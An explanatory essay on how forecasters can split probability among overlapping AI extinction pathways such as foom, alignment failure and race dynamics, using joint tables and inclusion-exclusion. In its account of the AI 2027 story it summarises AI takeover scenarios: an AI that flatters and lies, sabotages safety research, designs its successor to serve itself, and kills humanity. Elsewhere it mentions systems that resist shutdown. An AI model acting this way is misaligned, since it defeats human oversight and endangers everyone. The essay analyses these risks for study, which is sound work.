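# Dividing probability among overlapping AI extinction scenarios, and the problem of naming one main pathway

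## The question of which pathway would lead to extinction

Some AI researchers think AI could one day cause human extinction. Forecasters who take that possibility seriously also want to know how it would happen, so people who write surveys and prediction markets ask them which pathway would be responsible if AI did cause extinction. A pathway is a named way AI could lead to extinction, such as a system improving itself until no one can control it, or a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

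The proposed pathways to extinction usually overlap. For example, a company racing to beat its rivals may release a system whose goals nobody has checked. If that system then kills everyone, both the race and the system's goals are causes. A forecaster who has to name one of them as the main pathway is predicting what will happen and also, often without noticing, choosing how to classify an outcome with more than one cause.

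### Seven pathways

A convenient list comes from Logan Zoellner, in *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)*, which he posted on his Substack and on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. The post is no older than November 2023, since one of its stories features Grok, a chatbot that the company xAI launched that month. His seven pathways are:

- Foom: an AI passes a critical threshold and then improves itself so fast that its abilities far outrun any human response (in Zoellner's story, within minutes or days).
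- Terminator: an AI ignores its creators' directions and decides to take over, as Skynet does in the films.
- Alignment failure: developers build an AI that seems good but has subtly misstated goals, so that a system meant to maximise happiness ends up stimulating the pleasure centres of people bred for the purpose.
- AI race, or race dynamics: competition between companies or states leads them to build and deploy AI faster and less carefully, in his story up to a war between American and Chinese AI weapons that nobody survives.
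- Vulnerable world: once a technology exists with which one group could kill everyone, sooner or later some group does.
- Economic competition: AI outcompetes people at every job until they run out of money and starve, much as the car did away with most horses.
- Gradual replacement: people merge with machines or upload themselves, until hardly anyone is left whom we would recognise as human.

Alignment failure usually means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Zoellner uses the term more narrowly, but by the usual definition his Terminator scenario is also an alignment failure.

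Zoellner made the list to explain why, in a survey he had seen, people's probabilities of extinction from AI clustered at the low and high ends. He reasoned that the answers would form a single hump if people differed only over details, so two humps suggested that they arrive at their numbers in fundamentally different ways. One possible reason is that they have different pathways in mind.

The two humps are weaker evidence than they look, as one reader pointed out in reply. Very small and very large probabilities are easier to compare as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because the step from 10% to 1% is then about as long as the step from 1% to 0.1%. On this scale, the lowest and highest ranges of survey answers extend indefinitely, while the middle ranges are short. Suppose opinion forms one very broad bell curve on this scale, centred on 8% with a standard deviation of 5 log-odds units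 (the reader's rough fit). About 34% of people would then give a probability below 1%, and 17% would give one above 90%, but only 13% would give one between 50% and 90%. A chart of these answers would have a bump at each end even though they all came from a single population. Zoellner may still be right about the cause of the disagreement, but he needs better evidence than the shape of the chart.

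He also rated how plausible each pathway was, but those ratings are now dated. He called foom extremely unlikely because he thought progress was gradual and limited by computing power. He found the AI race and the vulnerable world the most plausible. By September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, was publicly worried about AI building smarter versions of itself, which he said "is happening faster than we thought", according to Gaydio.

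### The total and the share

Zoellner thought the AI race was the most likely of the bad scenarios, but he ranked it second to foom in how likely it was to end in extinction. These are two different probabilities, and neither is enough to determine which pathway would lead to extinction.

Start with the total, the probability that AI causes human extinction at all (by some date, which people often forget to give). A pathway's share is the probability that the pathway was present, or counts as the main one, given that AI caused extinction. Multiplying the two gives the probability that extinction happens and the pathway gets the blame:

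$$P(\text{extinction and pathway}) = P(\text{extinction}) \times P(\text{pathway} \mid \text{extinction})$$

Someone who puts the total probability of extinction from AI at 10%, and one pathway's share of that total at 40%, gives that pathway a 4% probability. Someone with a total of 40% and a share of 10% also arrives at 4%, though the two disagree about both figures. Shares don't measure how worried a person is, so a sceptic whose total is 0.1% can agree exactly with a pessimist about them.

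A pathway's share also differs from its deadliness, the chance of extinction if the pathway occurs. If, to use invented numbers, foom has a 2% chance of happening and would kill everyone half the time, it contributes 1 percentage point of extinction risk. An all-out AI race with a 50% chance of happening that would kill everyone 6% of the time contributes 3 points, although it is much less deadly. With a total extinction risk of 10%, foom would be present in 10% of extinctions and the race in 30%. Someone who hears "foom is the most dangerous scenario" and assigns it a large share for that reason has confused deadliness with share.

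The phrase "was present, or counts as the main one" obscures a bigger difficulty. Pathways can overlap, meaning that two or more are present in the same course of events. If, of 100 possible extinctions, 30 involved race dynamics but no alignment failure, 20 involved alignment failure but no race, and 50 involved both, then race dynamics would be present in 80% of cases and alignment failure in 70%. These shares correctly add up to 150% because the 50 overlapping cases count toward both.

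Shares have to add up to 100% only if the categories form a partition, meaning that every case falls into exactly one category, as with "extinction before 2040" and "extinction in 2040 or later". Zoellner's seven pathways don't form a partition, because some cases fit several of them and others may fit none (he has no category for "something else").

Choosing one main pathway from overlapping categories requires deciding which category gets the overlapping cases. A forecasting site should make that decision in the question's resolution rule, the written rule for determining which answer is correct. In the example above, a forecaster with the same beliefs about the world would give race dynamics 80% as the main pathway if the rule assigns them all 50 overlapping cases, and 30% if it assigns them none.

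### Three ways of asking

Most questions about pathways require forecasters to pick one answer, divide 100% among the answers, or give a yes or no (or a probability of yes) for each answer separately.

Manifold, a site where people trade on questions with a play currency called mana, has a market about survival rather than extinction, *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* Only one reason can win, and if several apply, the rules favour the one that seems most decisive. Each answer's price serves as its probability.

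In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) came close to asking people to divide 100% among scenarios. They asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to give the probability of each of five scenarios and of a sixth option for other scenarios. Of these, 75 replied. People were asked to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so an individual's numbers need not add up to 100%. Clarke and his colleagues tried to keep the scenarios separate. For instance, their description of misuse excluded misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI. Even so, Clarke warned a reader in 2023 that the scenarios overlapped. Where the instructions don't cover an overlap, each respondent has to decide how to count it, so two researchers with identical beliefs can give different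 numbers.

Asking about each pathway separately means respondents don't have to choose just one. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* describes a two-question survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied. One question was about the risk from humanity doing too little technical safety research, and the other was about the risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. A single catastrophe could easily involve both, and a respondent could count it in both answers.

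The drawback is that the answers no longer look like a ranking of rivals. In Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, thirteen answers stood at between 15% and 55%, with Anthropic the highest, and together they came to 365%. These figures can't be shares of 100%, but they could be thirteen separate probabilities, in which case their sum is the number of answers a forecaster expects to be right. Traders would then have to expect between three and four organisations to be "primarily" responsible for the same extinction, which seems like a lot. The market is small, and probably nobody has bothered to make the probabilities consistent.

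There is less reason than usual to trust market prices on which pathway would lead to extinction. Ihor Kendiukhov runs a market on how AI would kill everyone, and his *AI Doom Markets* notes that a slow monopolisation of resources was ahead of an engineered pandemic. A commenter replied that traders in many of these markets cannot gain from shares that pay out on extinction, so the prices amount to a poll in which people with more mana get more votes. That seems right, because the usual argument for trusting a market price is that traders who are wrong lose money to those who are right, and traders who correctly predict extinction would not survive to collect their winnings.

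### The argument of September 2026

Mostly specialists cared about these distinctions until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Two days later, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, 2026).

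Much of the reaction was about whether anyone should state such a number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a probability implies expertise and evidence, when nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Harford (2026) was also unimpressed in *The problem with P(doom)*, where "P(doom)" is short for the probability of doom. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such estimates is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

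All of this applies to shares at least as much as to totals, since a share is a judgement about how an event that has never happened would unfold. But Gold allows that subjective probabilities can be useful for comparing beliefs, and they would have been useful in the September argument, because the participants were talking about different things. Coxon complained that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", which combines race dynamics with something like foom. Hubinger's complaint was that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport took Hubinger to mean something much narrower, namely programs that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks, and that carry out whatever a language model suggests. He proposed that companies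 stop building them. If Hubinger's 10% comes mainly from superintelligence that nobody knows how to align, banning today's hacking agents might barely change it. Newport does not believe that agents of this kind can become superintelligent on their own.

That is better support for Zoellner's explanation than his survey chart was, though it comes from a handful of people, and nobody had asked them to state their shares. Press coverage added more lists. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* called doom "a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe" and listed bad actors with AI weapons, systems that resist shutdown, and AI improving AI. An AI researcher's five scenarios in Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* included engineered pandemics, nuclear miscalculation and social disruption through misinformation. Most of those are ways for people to die, and nearly any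 of Zoellner's pathways could end in a pandemic.

The pathway matters to anyone deciding what to do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers took up the subject a month later, after agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives the case for such work: if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Whether they could do that depends on how much of the risk comes from pathways that mathematical work can affect, which can't be determined from a total of 10% alone.

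### Doom that falls short of extinction

The public estimates also cover different outcomes. Axios pointed out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who joined in that September, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, but Axios set that figure beside Hinton's for extinction. *Varieties of Doom* also includes the failure to reach a future of immortality and abundance. Gowers considers only extinction, as does Shendruk (2026) in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, although she changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which would make his claim much more alarming.

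A looser definition raises the total probability and can also change how the pathways rank. A pathway that leaves people alive but permanently powerless accounts for no extinctions but might account for a large share of "doom". Clarke and colleagues asked about existential catastrophe, and one of their five scenarios ends with humanity losing only some of its influence over the future. Zoellner had the same problem with gradual replacement, which he rated as either virtually certain or impossible, depending on whether humans turning into another species counts as extinction.

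Definitions can also be too narrow. Manifold's *What will be the P(doom) of these individuals* defines P(doom) as the probability that misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity. Under this definition, every case of doom involves alignment failure, and a cult that kills everyone with an obedient AI does not count. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes two Metaculus questions about smaller disasters that are similarly narrow. They require the AI to malfunction and exclude disasters that people ordered or caused through negligence. A forecaster who divides the total from such a question among Zoellner's seven pathways is dividing a number that already excludes some of them.

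## Foom, alignment failure and race dynamics describe different parts of one story

Most of the pathways on a list like Zoellner's describe different aspects of an extinction scenario. Foom is about how fast an AI's abilities grew, and alignment failure is about what was wrong with its goals. Race dynamics are a reason people took the risk. Misuse means somebody intended harm, and an engineered pandemic is a way for people to die. A single course of events can involve all five.

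### Speed, goals, pressure, intent and means

Foom describes how fast AI improves itself compared with how fast people can respond, whatever the AI's goals. A company with no rivals and a perfectly obedient system could go through a foom, and everyone might be fine afterwards. The definition is vague about time. Zoellner had minutes or days in mind and others have months, so two forecasters can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was a foom.

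Alignment failure usually means that an AI has goals its developers did not intend and would reject. This can happen slowly, in a company under no pressure, and in systems too weak to hurt anybody. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) points out that an AI with unintended goals isn't necessarily a problem as long as people have enough power to stop it.

An AI that obeys a terrorist's order to attack is hard to classify. Its developers did not intend the attack, so on a literal reading this is an alignment failure. The usual answer is that the developers wanted an AI that follows instructions and got one, and that the bad goal was the terrorist's. This answer works less well if the company trained the model to refuse such requests, because the model then failed to do what its developers intended. Most people would still call it misuse, but a question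 writer who wants everyone to count it the same way has to specify the category.

Race dynamics require a rivalry that makes the rivals faster and less careful. If two companies compete fiercely but each would have run the same safety tests without the other, there are no race dynamics in this sense. This pathway is harder to observe than the others because it depends on what people would otherwise have done. It doesn't require a misaligned AI, since generals can also be careless with AI weapons that work as instructed.

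Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, though not necessarily to kill everyone. Some people do want to kill everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995 in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people, and the cult lacked the means to kill everyone.

The means of killing people can also be present without the intent. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts had to respond to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. A terrorist or a misaligned AI could release a similar virus on purpose. Answering "a pandemic" when asked how AI would kill everyone therefore says almost nothing about speed, goals, pressure or intent.

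### The race ending of "AI 2027"

A detailed story lets us check which pathways are present at each point. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells such a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, and in the "race" ending humanity dies out in 2030.

OpenBrain's models are called Agent-1 to Agent-5. A 10× speed-up in the table means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in algorithms in one week as it would have made in ten weeks without AI.

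| When | What happens | Speed-up | Alignment failure | Race dynamics | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 to speed up its own research | 1.5× | Minor (flattery, a few lies) | Yes | Feared |
| Early 2027 | China steals Agent-2, and the US retaliates with cyberattacks | 3× | Minor | Yes | Feared |
| March–July 2027 | Agent-3 takes over all the coding | 4×, then 10× | Yes, but not hostile | Yes | Feared |
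| September–October 2027 | Agent-4 sabotages safety research, and OpenBrain keeps using it | 50× | Yes, hostile | Yes | No |
| Late 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 | Superintelligence | Yes, hostile | Yes | No |
| 2028 | Both countries let their AIs run the arms build-up | Superintelligence | Yes, hostile | Yes | No |
| 2029 | The AIs arrange a peace deal and a joint successor | Superintelligence | Yes, hostile | Over | No |
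| Mid-2030 | The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the rest | Superintelligence | Yes, hostile | Over | No |

The race matters most in October 2027. OpenBrain's safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4, but their evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. A month later China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the Americans refuse because they are winning.

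However, the race ends months before anyone dies. Someone who looked only at 2030 would see a misaligned AI with biological weapons and no competition. Race dynamics are part of this extinction only if the question covers the whole course of events, and a resolution rule should specify whether it does.

Whether the story contains a foom depends on how fast a foom has to be. OpenBrain goes from an AI that codes better than any human to one that beats people at everything in nine months, between March and December 2027. That is far slower than Zoellner's version, but it seems close enough to count, because OpenBrain's own staff can barely follow what is happening by September, and December is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of staying in control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought AI could plausibly improve up to five times more slowly than it does in their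 story. At the slowest of those speeds, a year's progress would take five years, and few people would call that a foom.

Officials in the story worry about misuse, but it never happens. In July 2027, outside testers train a smaller version of Agent-3 on the right data and find that it can guide amateurs through designing a bioweapon. The government thinks terrorists would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation if they got hold of the model, but they don't. Three years later, an AI decides to use biological weapons and kills almost everyone.

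A single story can show that these pathways could occur together, but not how often they would. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and noted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true.

The other ending starts from the same moment, with the same hostile Agent-4, fast research and rival two months behind, but humans stay in control. So the story treats human extinction as avoidable even when foom, alignment failure and a race are all present.

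### What was known about self-improvement in late 2026

The evidence on foom was mixed in late 2026, and it was changing faster than the evidence on the other pathways. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

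The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, was much more confident in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Everyone who wrote the update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

Research can speed up without a foom. In the story, people are still managing the research when it runs at three times its normal pace, and they lose track of it somewhere between 10× and 50×. If the AI Futures Project is right, a forecaster should raise the probability of a foom. That doesn't mean foom's share of extinctions should rise by as much, or that alignment failure's share should fall, because the same extinctions can involve both.

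### A slow extinction with obedient machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs neither a sudden jump in AI ability nor a plot by AI systems. It observes that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to run. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, for example, which gives workers money to spend and companies a reason to make what workers want. Governments depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers.

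If AI does all this work better and more cheaply than people, institutions no longer depend on people to do it. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, much as some oil-rich states do now. People might try to use one institution to protect themselves from another, for example by having the state redistribute the wealth, but then they depend entirely on a state that needs them less and less.

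In the worst case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and nobody finds it profitable to maintain the supply chains that keep people alive. This is close to what Zoellner called economic competition.

This scenario involves neither foom nor misuse, since AI can improve at an ordinary pace throughout and nobody has to intend harm. It does involve race dynamics as defined above, because companies and states hand over control faster than they otherwise would for fear of falling behind. Someone who takes "race" to mean a rush to build superintelligence might well disagree.

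It is harder to judge whether alignment failure is present. Each AI system can do exactly what its developers asked, so alignment has not failed by the usual definition. But Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. In that sense, their scenario is full of misalignment. Two forecasters who both find the scenario convincing could therefore disagree about whether alignment has failed.

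It is also unclear how people would die. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance to an extinction of this general kind, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination. That is a very high estimate, and the step from powerlessness to death is the least supported part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues call extinction plausible, but they spend most of their paper on how people would lose influence and only a few paragraphs on why people would then fail to survive. A reader could accept nearly everything they write about lost influence and still expect people to survive in large numbers, well fed but powerless.

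People living through the milder version of gradual disempowerment might find it hard to distinguish from *AI 2027*. In that story, people in 2029 are obsolete, live on a generous basic income and follow the advice of AI systems that run almost everything. The two scenarios differ in the AI's goals, which the people in *AI 2027* misunderstand until they die.

### Lists that mix the questions

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Malicious use is about people's intent, the AI race is about competitive pressure, and rogue AI is about the AI's goals. Organizational risks, such as weak security or managers who suppress bad news, raise a sixth question, which is how competently people run an AI company.

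The race ending of *AI 2027* fits three of the four categories. It includes a race, a rogue AI, and poor security at OpenBrain that lets China steal a model. The categories also overlap within the paper that proposes them. Its argument about rogue AIs relies on competitive pressure to explain why anyone would deploy a system they can't fully control. Its section on malicious use covers people who deliberately release dangerous AI agents, which would produce a rogue AI through misuse.

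This overlap is not a mistake, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a list of "risk sources that warrant intervention". If a problem appears under two headings, two groups work on it, which does no harm. The overlap becomes a problem when someone uses such a list as the answer options for a question that allows only one answer.

In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), DeepMind's safety researchers classified published scenarios separately by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. One technical cause is specification gaming, in which training rewards the wrong behaviour and the AI learns it. Another is goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback was correct but the AI learned a different goal, which shows only in new situations. The path is either an AI that seeks power or many interconnected AI systems that people depend on and can't easily switch off.

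A scenario can have both technical causes, and the review lists Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI under both. Agent-4 would fit the power-seeking path, with specification gaming as at least part of the cause, because OpenBrain's training could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. The scheme leaves out the race and the speed of research because it covers only what goes wrong inside the technology and what the technology then does.

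Even with narrower questions, people disagree about how to classify individual cases. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* follows much of DeepMind's classification but moves Cohen's scenario from specification gaming to goal misgeneralization. A taxonomy by Critch and Tsimerman avoids listing a case twice by ranking its categories and putting each case in the first one that fits.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, goes furthest in separating the questions and uses seven:

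- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI does harm by succeeding at something or by failing
- whether the source is a human, an AI or both
- whether one agent is involved or many
- whether the causes form a simple chain or feed back on each other
- whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others
- whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on effect

Chin describes six risks this way. Sudden loss of control, for instance, involves a single AI and a simple chain of causes, while gradual loss of control involves many agents and feedback.

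Both those risks have speed in their names, but none of the seven questions is about speed. This is a gap for studying foom, because a single AI could also take over slowly. The race appears under geopolitical risk, as a knock-on effect that ends in war, and three of the seven answers for that risk are "variable".

Each of Chin's six risks also still combines several features. In one of his examples, an authoritarian regime uses AI for a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system after an AI race, which fits at least two of his rows. The seven questions can describe this scenario without the choice between risks that the six names require.

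### Is a race a pathway or only a risk factor?

Some people would take race dynamics off the list because a race doesn't itself kill anyone. The word "risk" adds to the confusion because, as Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, people use it both for an unwanted event and for the cause of one. Power-seeking AI and insufficient testing are therefore both called risks.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks from risk factors. An existential risk is a particular way for humanity to lose its future, such as an asteroid impact or an unaligned AI. A risk factor raises the total probability of such a catastrophe, perhaps through several different risks. His main example is war between great powers, which could push countries to develop more dangerous weapons and make it harder for them to cooperate on anything else. Smoking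 is a risk factor in medicine because it makes both lung cancer and heart disease more likely, although the death certificate gives the disease as the cause.

Ord measures a factor by how much the total risk would fall if the factor were as low as it could be:

$$\text{contribution} = P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{factor at its present level}) - P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{factor at its minimum})$$

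Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction from AI is 10% and would be 4% if nobody raced. Racing then adds 6 percentage points. But race dynamics could be present in scenarios that account for 8 of the 10 points, if 2 of those 8 come from scenarios where people would have built the same fatal system a little later without a race.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and separately lists "risk amplifiers" that make all three worse. Race dynamics are one of these amplifiers, along with accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures. There is a good case for this, because a race can make almost any other pathway more likely but kills people only through one of them, so listing it as a separate pathway counts the same deaths twice. Including it would also make it hard to justify leaving out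 indifference, bad regulation or anything else that leads people to take risks.

But foom and alignment failure don't kill anybody on their own either. A foom could be harmless if the system has good goals, and a misaligned system is harmless if people can switch it off. Ruling out the race because it needs another cause would also rule out most of the list, leaving only the means of death, such as pandemics and drones. In Zoellner's version, the race is arguably closer to the killing than alignment failure is, since it ends in a war fought with AI weapons that may be working as designed.

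Some catastrophes would have little cause other than competitive pressure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* offers the comparison of fossil fuels, which change the climate even though they work as intended and nobody is misusing them. Gradual disempowerment is similar, because it involves no foom, no misuse and, by the usual definition, no alignment failure. A survey that left out race dynamics would have to put these extinctions under "other".

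Race dynamics are probably a contributing factor in some extinction scenarios and the main driver in others. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* treats AI itself in a similar way, since AI can cause a catastrophe directly, make other dangers worse, or make other risk factors worse. In *AI 2027* the race is a contributing factor, because it explains why OpenBrain kept running Agent-4 but not why Agent-4 wanted people out of the way. In gradual disempowerment, the race is the main driver. A list of pathways should therefore include race dynamics as a separate yes-or-no question, so that people can assign probability to the race without taking any from alignment failure.

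## How to put probabilities on categories that overlap

Suppose a forecaster asks three yes-or-no questions about an extinction: was there a foom, was there an alignment failure, and were there race dynamics? A joint table gives a probability to each of the eight possible combinations of answers, so it shows how likely each pathway is and how the pathways overlap.

The numbers in the table below are purely illustrative. They are percentages of the cases in which AI causes human extinction.

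| Foom (F) | Alignment failure (A) | Race dynamics (R) | Probability, given extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 8% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 22% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2% |
| No | Yes | No | 10% |
| No | No | Yes | 14% |
| Yes | No | No | 1% |
| No | No | No | 13% |

The race ending of *AI 2027* belongs in the top row if nine months is fast enough to count as a foom, and in the 22% row if it isn't. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the row with race dynamics alone, because its machines are obedient and its companies compete. The bottom row is for everything else, such as a cult that kills everyone with an obedient AI that nobody rushed to build.

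The rows form a partition, so they add up to 100%. A pathway's share is the sum of the rows in which it is present:

- Foom: 30 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 41%
- Alignment failure: 30 + 8 + 22 + 10 = 70%
- Race dynamics: 30 + 22 + 2 + 14 = 68%

These shares add up to 179% because overlapping cases count more than once. The 30% of cases with all three pathways count three times, the 32% with two count twice, and the 25% with one count once, which gives 90 + 64 + 25 = 179. The remaining 13% involve none of the three and add nothing. The average extinction in this table therefore involves 1.79 of the three pathways.

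Epidemiologists often get sums above 100%. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) lists risk factors for ischaemic heart disease in the European Union in 2019. Diet accounts for 56% of the healthy years lost to the disease, high blood pressure also for 56%, high cholesterol for 48% and tobacco for 27%. With seven more factors, the sum is 269%. Each percentage measures how much of the disease would disappear if that factor were at its safest level, which is slightly different from how often the factor is present. But the sum exceeds 100% for a similar reason. If a heart attack needed both a bad diet and high blood pressure, fixing either one would have prevented it, so it counts towards both.

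### Counting each extinction once

To find the probability that at least one of the three pathways was present, we have to remove the double counting. The standard method, inclusion-exclusion, is to add the three pathways' individual shares, subtract the overlap of each pair, and add back the overlap of all three.

$$P(F \text{ or } A \text{ or } R) = P(F)+P(A)+P(R)-P(F,A)-P(A,R)-P(F,R)+P(F,A,R)$$

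Foom and alignment failure are both present in 38% of cases (30% with a race and 8% without). Alignment failure and race dynamics overlap in 52%, and foom and race dynamics in 32%. So the calculation is

$$41+70+68-38-52-32+30=87$$

The last term adds back the 30% of extinctions that involve all three pathways. Adding the shares counts them three times and subtracting the pairs removes them three times, so without the last term they would not be counted at all. The answer agrees with the table, where 13% of extinctions involve none of the three.

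Adding the probabilities of overlapping categories is an obvious mistake when the sum is 179%, but it is much harder to spot when the numbers are small. Suppose the total probability of extinction from AI is 10%. The probability of extinction with foom is then 4.1%, with alignment failure 7.0%, and with race dynamics 6.8%. These add up to 17.9%, which looks reasonable, but the probability of an extinction involving at least one of the three is 8.7%.

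Another tempting repair is to divide every share by 1.79 so that they add up to 100%. Alignment failure then gets 39%, but 39% of what? Alignment failure was present in 70% of the extinctions and was the only one of the three in 10%. The 39% isn't the probability of any event in the table, and the rescaling hides the 13% of cases that none of the three pathways covers. (Splitting each overlapping case equally among its pathways gives different numbers again.)

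### What the shares alone leave open

A survey or market that asks about each pathway separately produces shares but no table. How much can a reader infer about the overlap?

Take alignment failure at 70% and race dynamics at 68%. Out of 100 extinctions, 30 have no alignment failure. Even if all 30 of those involved a race, there would still be 38 race cases left over, and they would have to involve alignment failure too. So the overlap is at least 38%. It can't be more than 68%, because that is all the race cases there are. In general,

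$$\max\bigl(0,\ P(A)+P(R)-1\bigr)\ \le\ P(A \text{ and } R)\ \le\ \min\bigl(P(A),\ P(R)\bigr)$$

These bounds are good for catching contradictions. A forecaster who gives two pathways 70% and 68% and also thinks they rarely occur together has made a mistake. But the bounds are usually too wide to be useful for much else. For foom and alignment failure, the overlap could be anywhere from 11% to 41%, and for any two pathways whose shares add to less than 100%, the lower bound is zero.

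The next table shows how much the other probabilities can still vary when foom is fixed at 41%, alignment failure at 70% and race dynamics at 68%, as they are in all three columns of numbers.

| Pathways present | Original table | All three never coincide | As much overlap as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 30% | 0% | 41% |
| Foom and alignment failure only | 8% | 21% | 0% |
| Alignment failure and race only | 22% | 38% | 27% |
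| Foom and race only | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Foom only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Alignment failure only | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| Race only | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| None | 13% | 0% | 30% |

Three forecasters with these beliefs would give identical answers to three separate questions. Yet one thinks these pathways cover every possible extinction, while another thinks 30% of extinctions involve none of them. They would also expect different results from a rule that ranks the pathways and assigns each overlapping case to the highest-ranked pathway involved, because those results depend on the overlaps.

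The three shares don't determine the table because it has eight unknown numbers, and the shares plus the requirement that everything adds up to 100% provide only four constraints. If the forecasters also gave the three pairwise overlaps, there would be seven constraints, and only one number would still be free. With the overlaps of the original table (38%, 52% and 32%), the probability of all three pathways has to lie between 29% and 32%, because anything outside that range makes some row negative. So for three pathways, asking about pairs is nearly enough to fill in the whole table, at least with these numbers.

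Each added pathway doubles the number of combinations. Zoellner's seven pathways have 128, so a full table needs 127 numbers (the last follows because the probabilities sum to 1). A forecaster who gives seven shares and 21 pairwise overlaps still needs 99 more numbers to complete the table. Many of the 128 probabilities would be close to zero, but the forecaster has to think about those combinations to know that.

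### Filling one cell at a time

Few people have a ready answer to "how likely is it that an extinction would involve foom, alignment failure and a race?" The question becomes easier in steps. First, how likely is it that there was a race? In the illustrative table the answer is 68%. Next, given a race, how likely is an alignment failure? Of the 68 race cases, 52 have one, which is about 76%. Finally, given both of those, how likely is a foom? It occurs in 30 of the 52, or about 58%. Multiplying the answers fills the cell:

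$$0.68 \times \frac{52}{68} \times \frac{30}{52} = 0.30$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds whether or not the pathways influence each other, because the probability at each step is conditional on the earlier answers.

The order doesn't affect the result either. Starting with foom, the calculation is 41/100 × 32/41 × 30/32, which is 30% again. But the questions are different. A forecaster who starts with foom and then considers the race finishes by estimating how likely an alignment failure is given both, which is 94%. It probably helps to start with whatever comes first in time, which will often be the race. A forecaster could also work through the steps in two orders and check whether the results match.

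The whole table takes seven answers of this kind. One is the probability of a race. Two are about alignment failure, which has a probability of 76% with a race and 56% without one. The other four are about foom:

| Race dynamics? | Alignment failure? | Probability of foom |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 58% |
| No | Yes | 44% |
| Yes | No | 13% |
| No | No | 7% |

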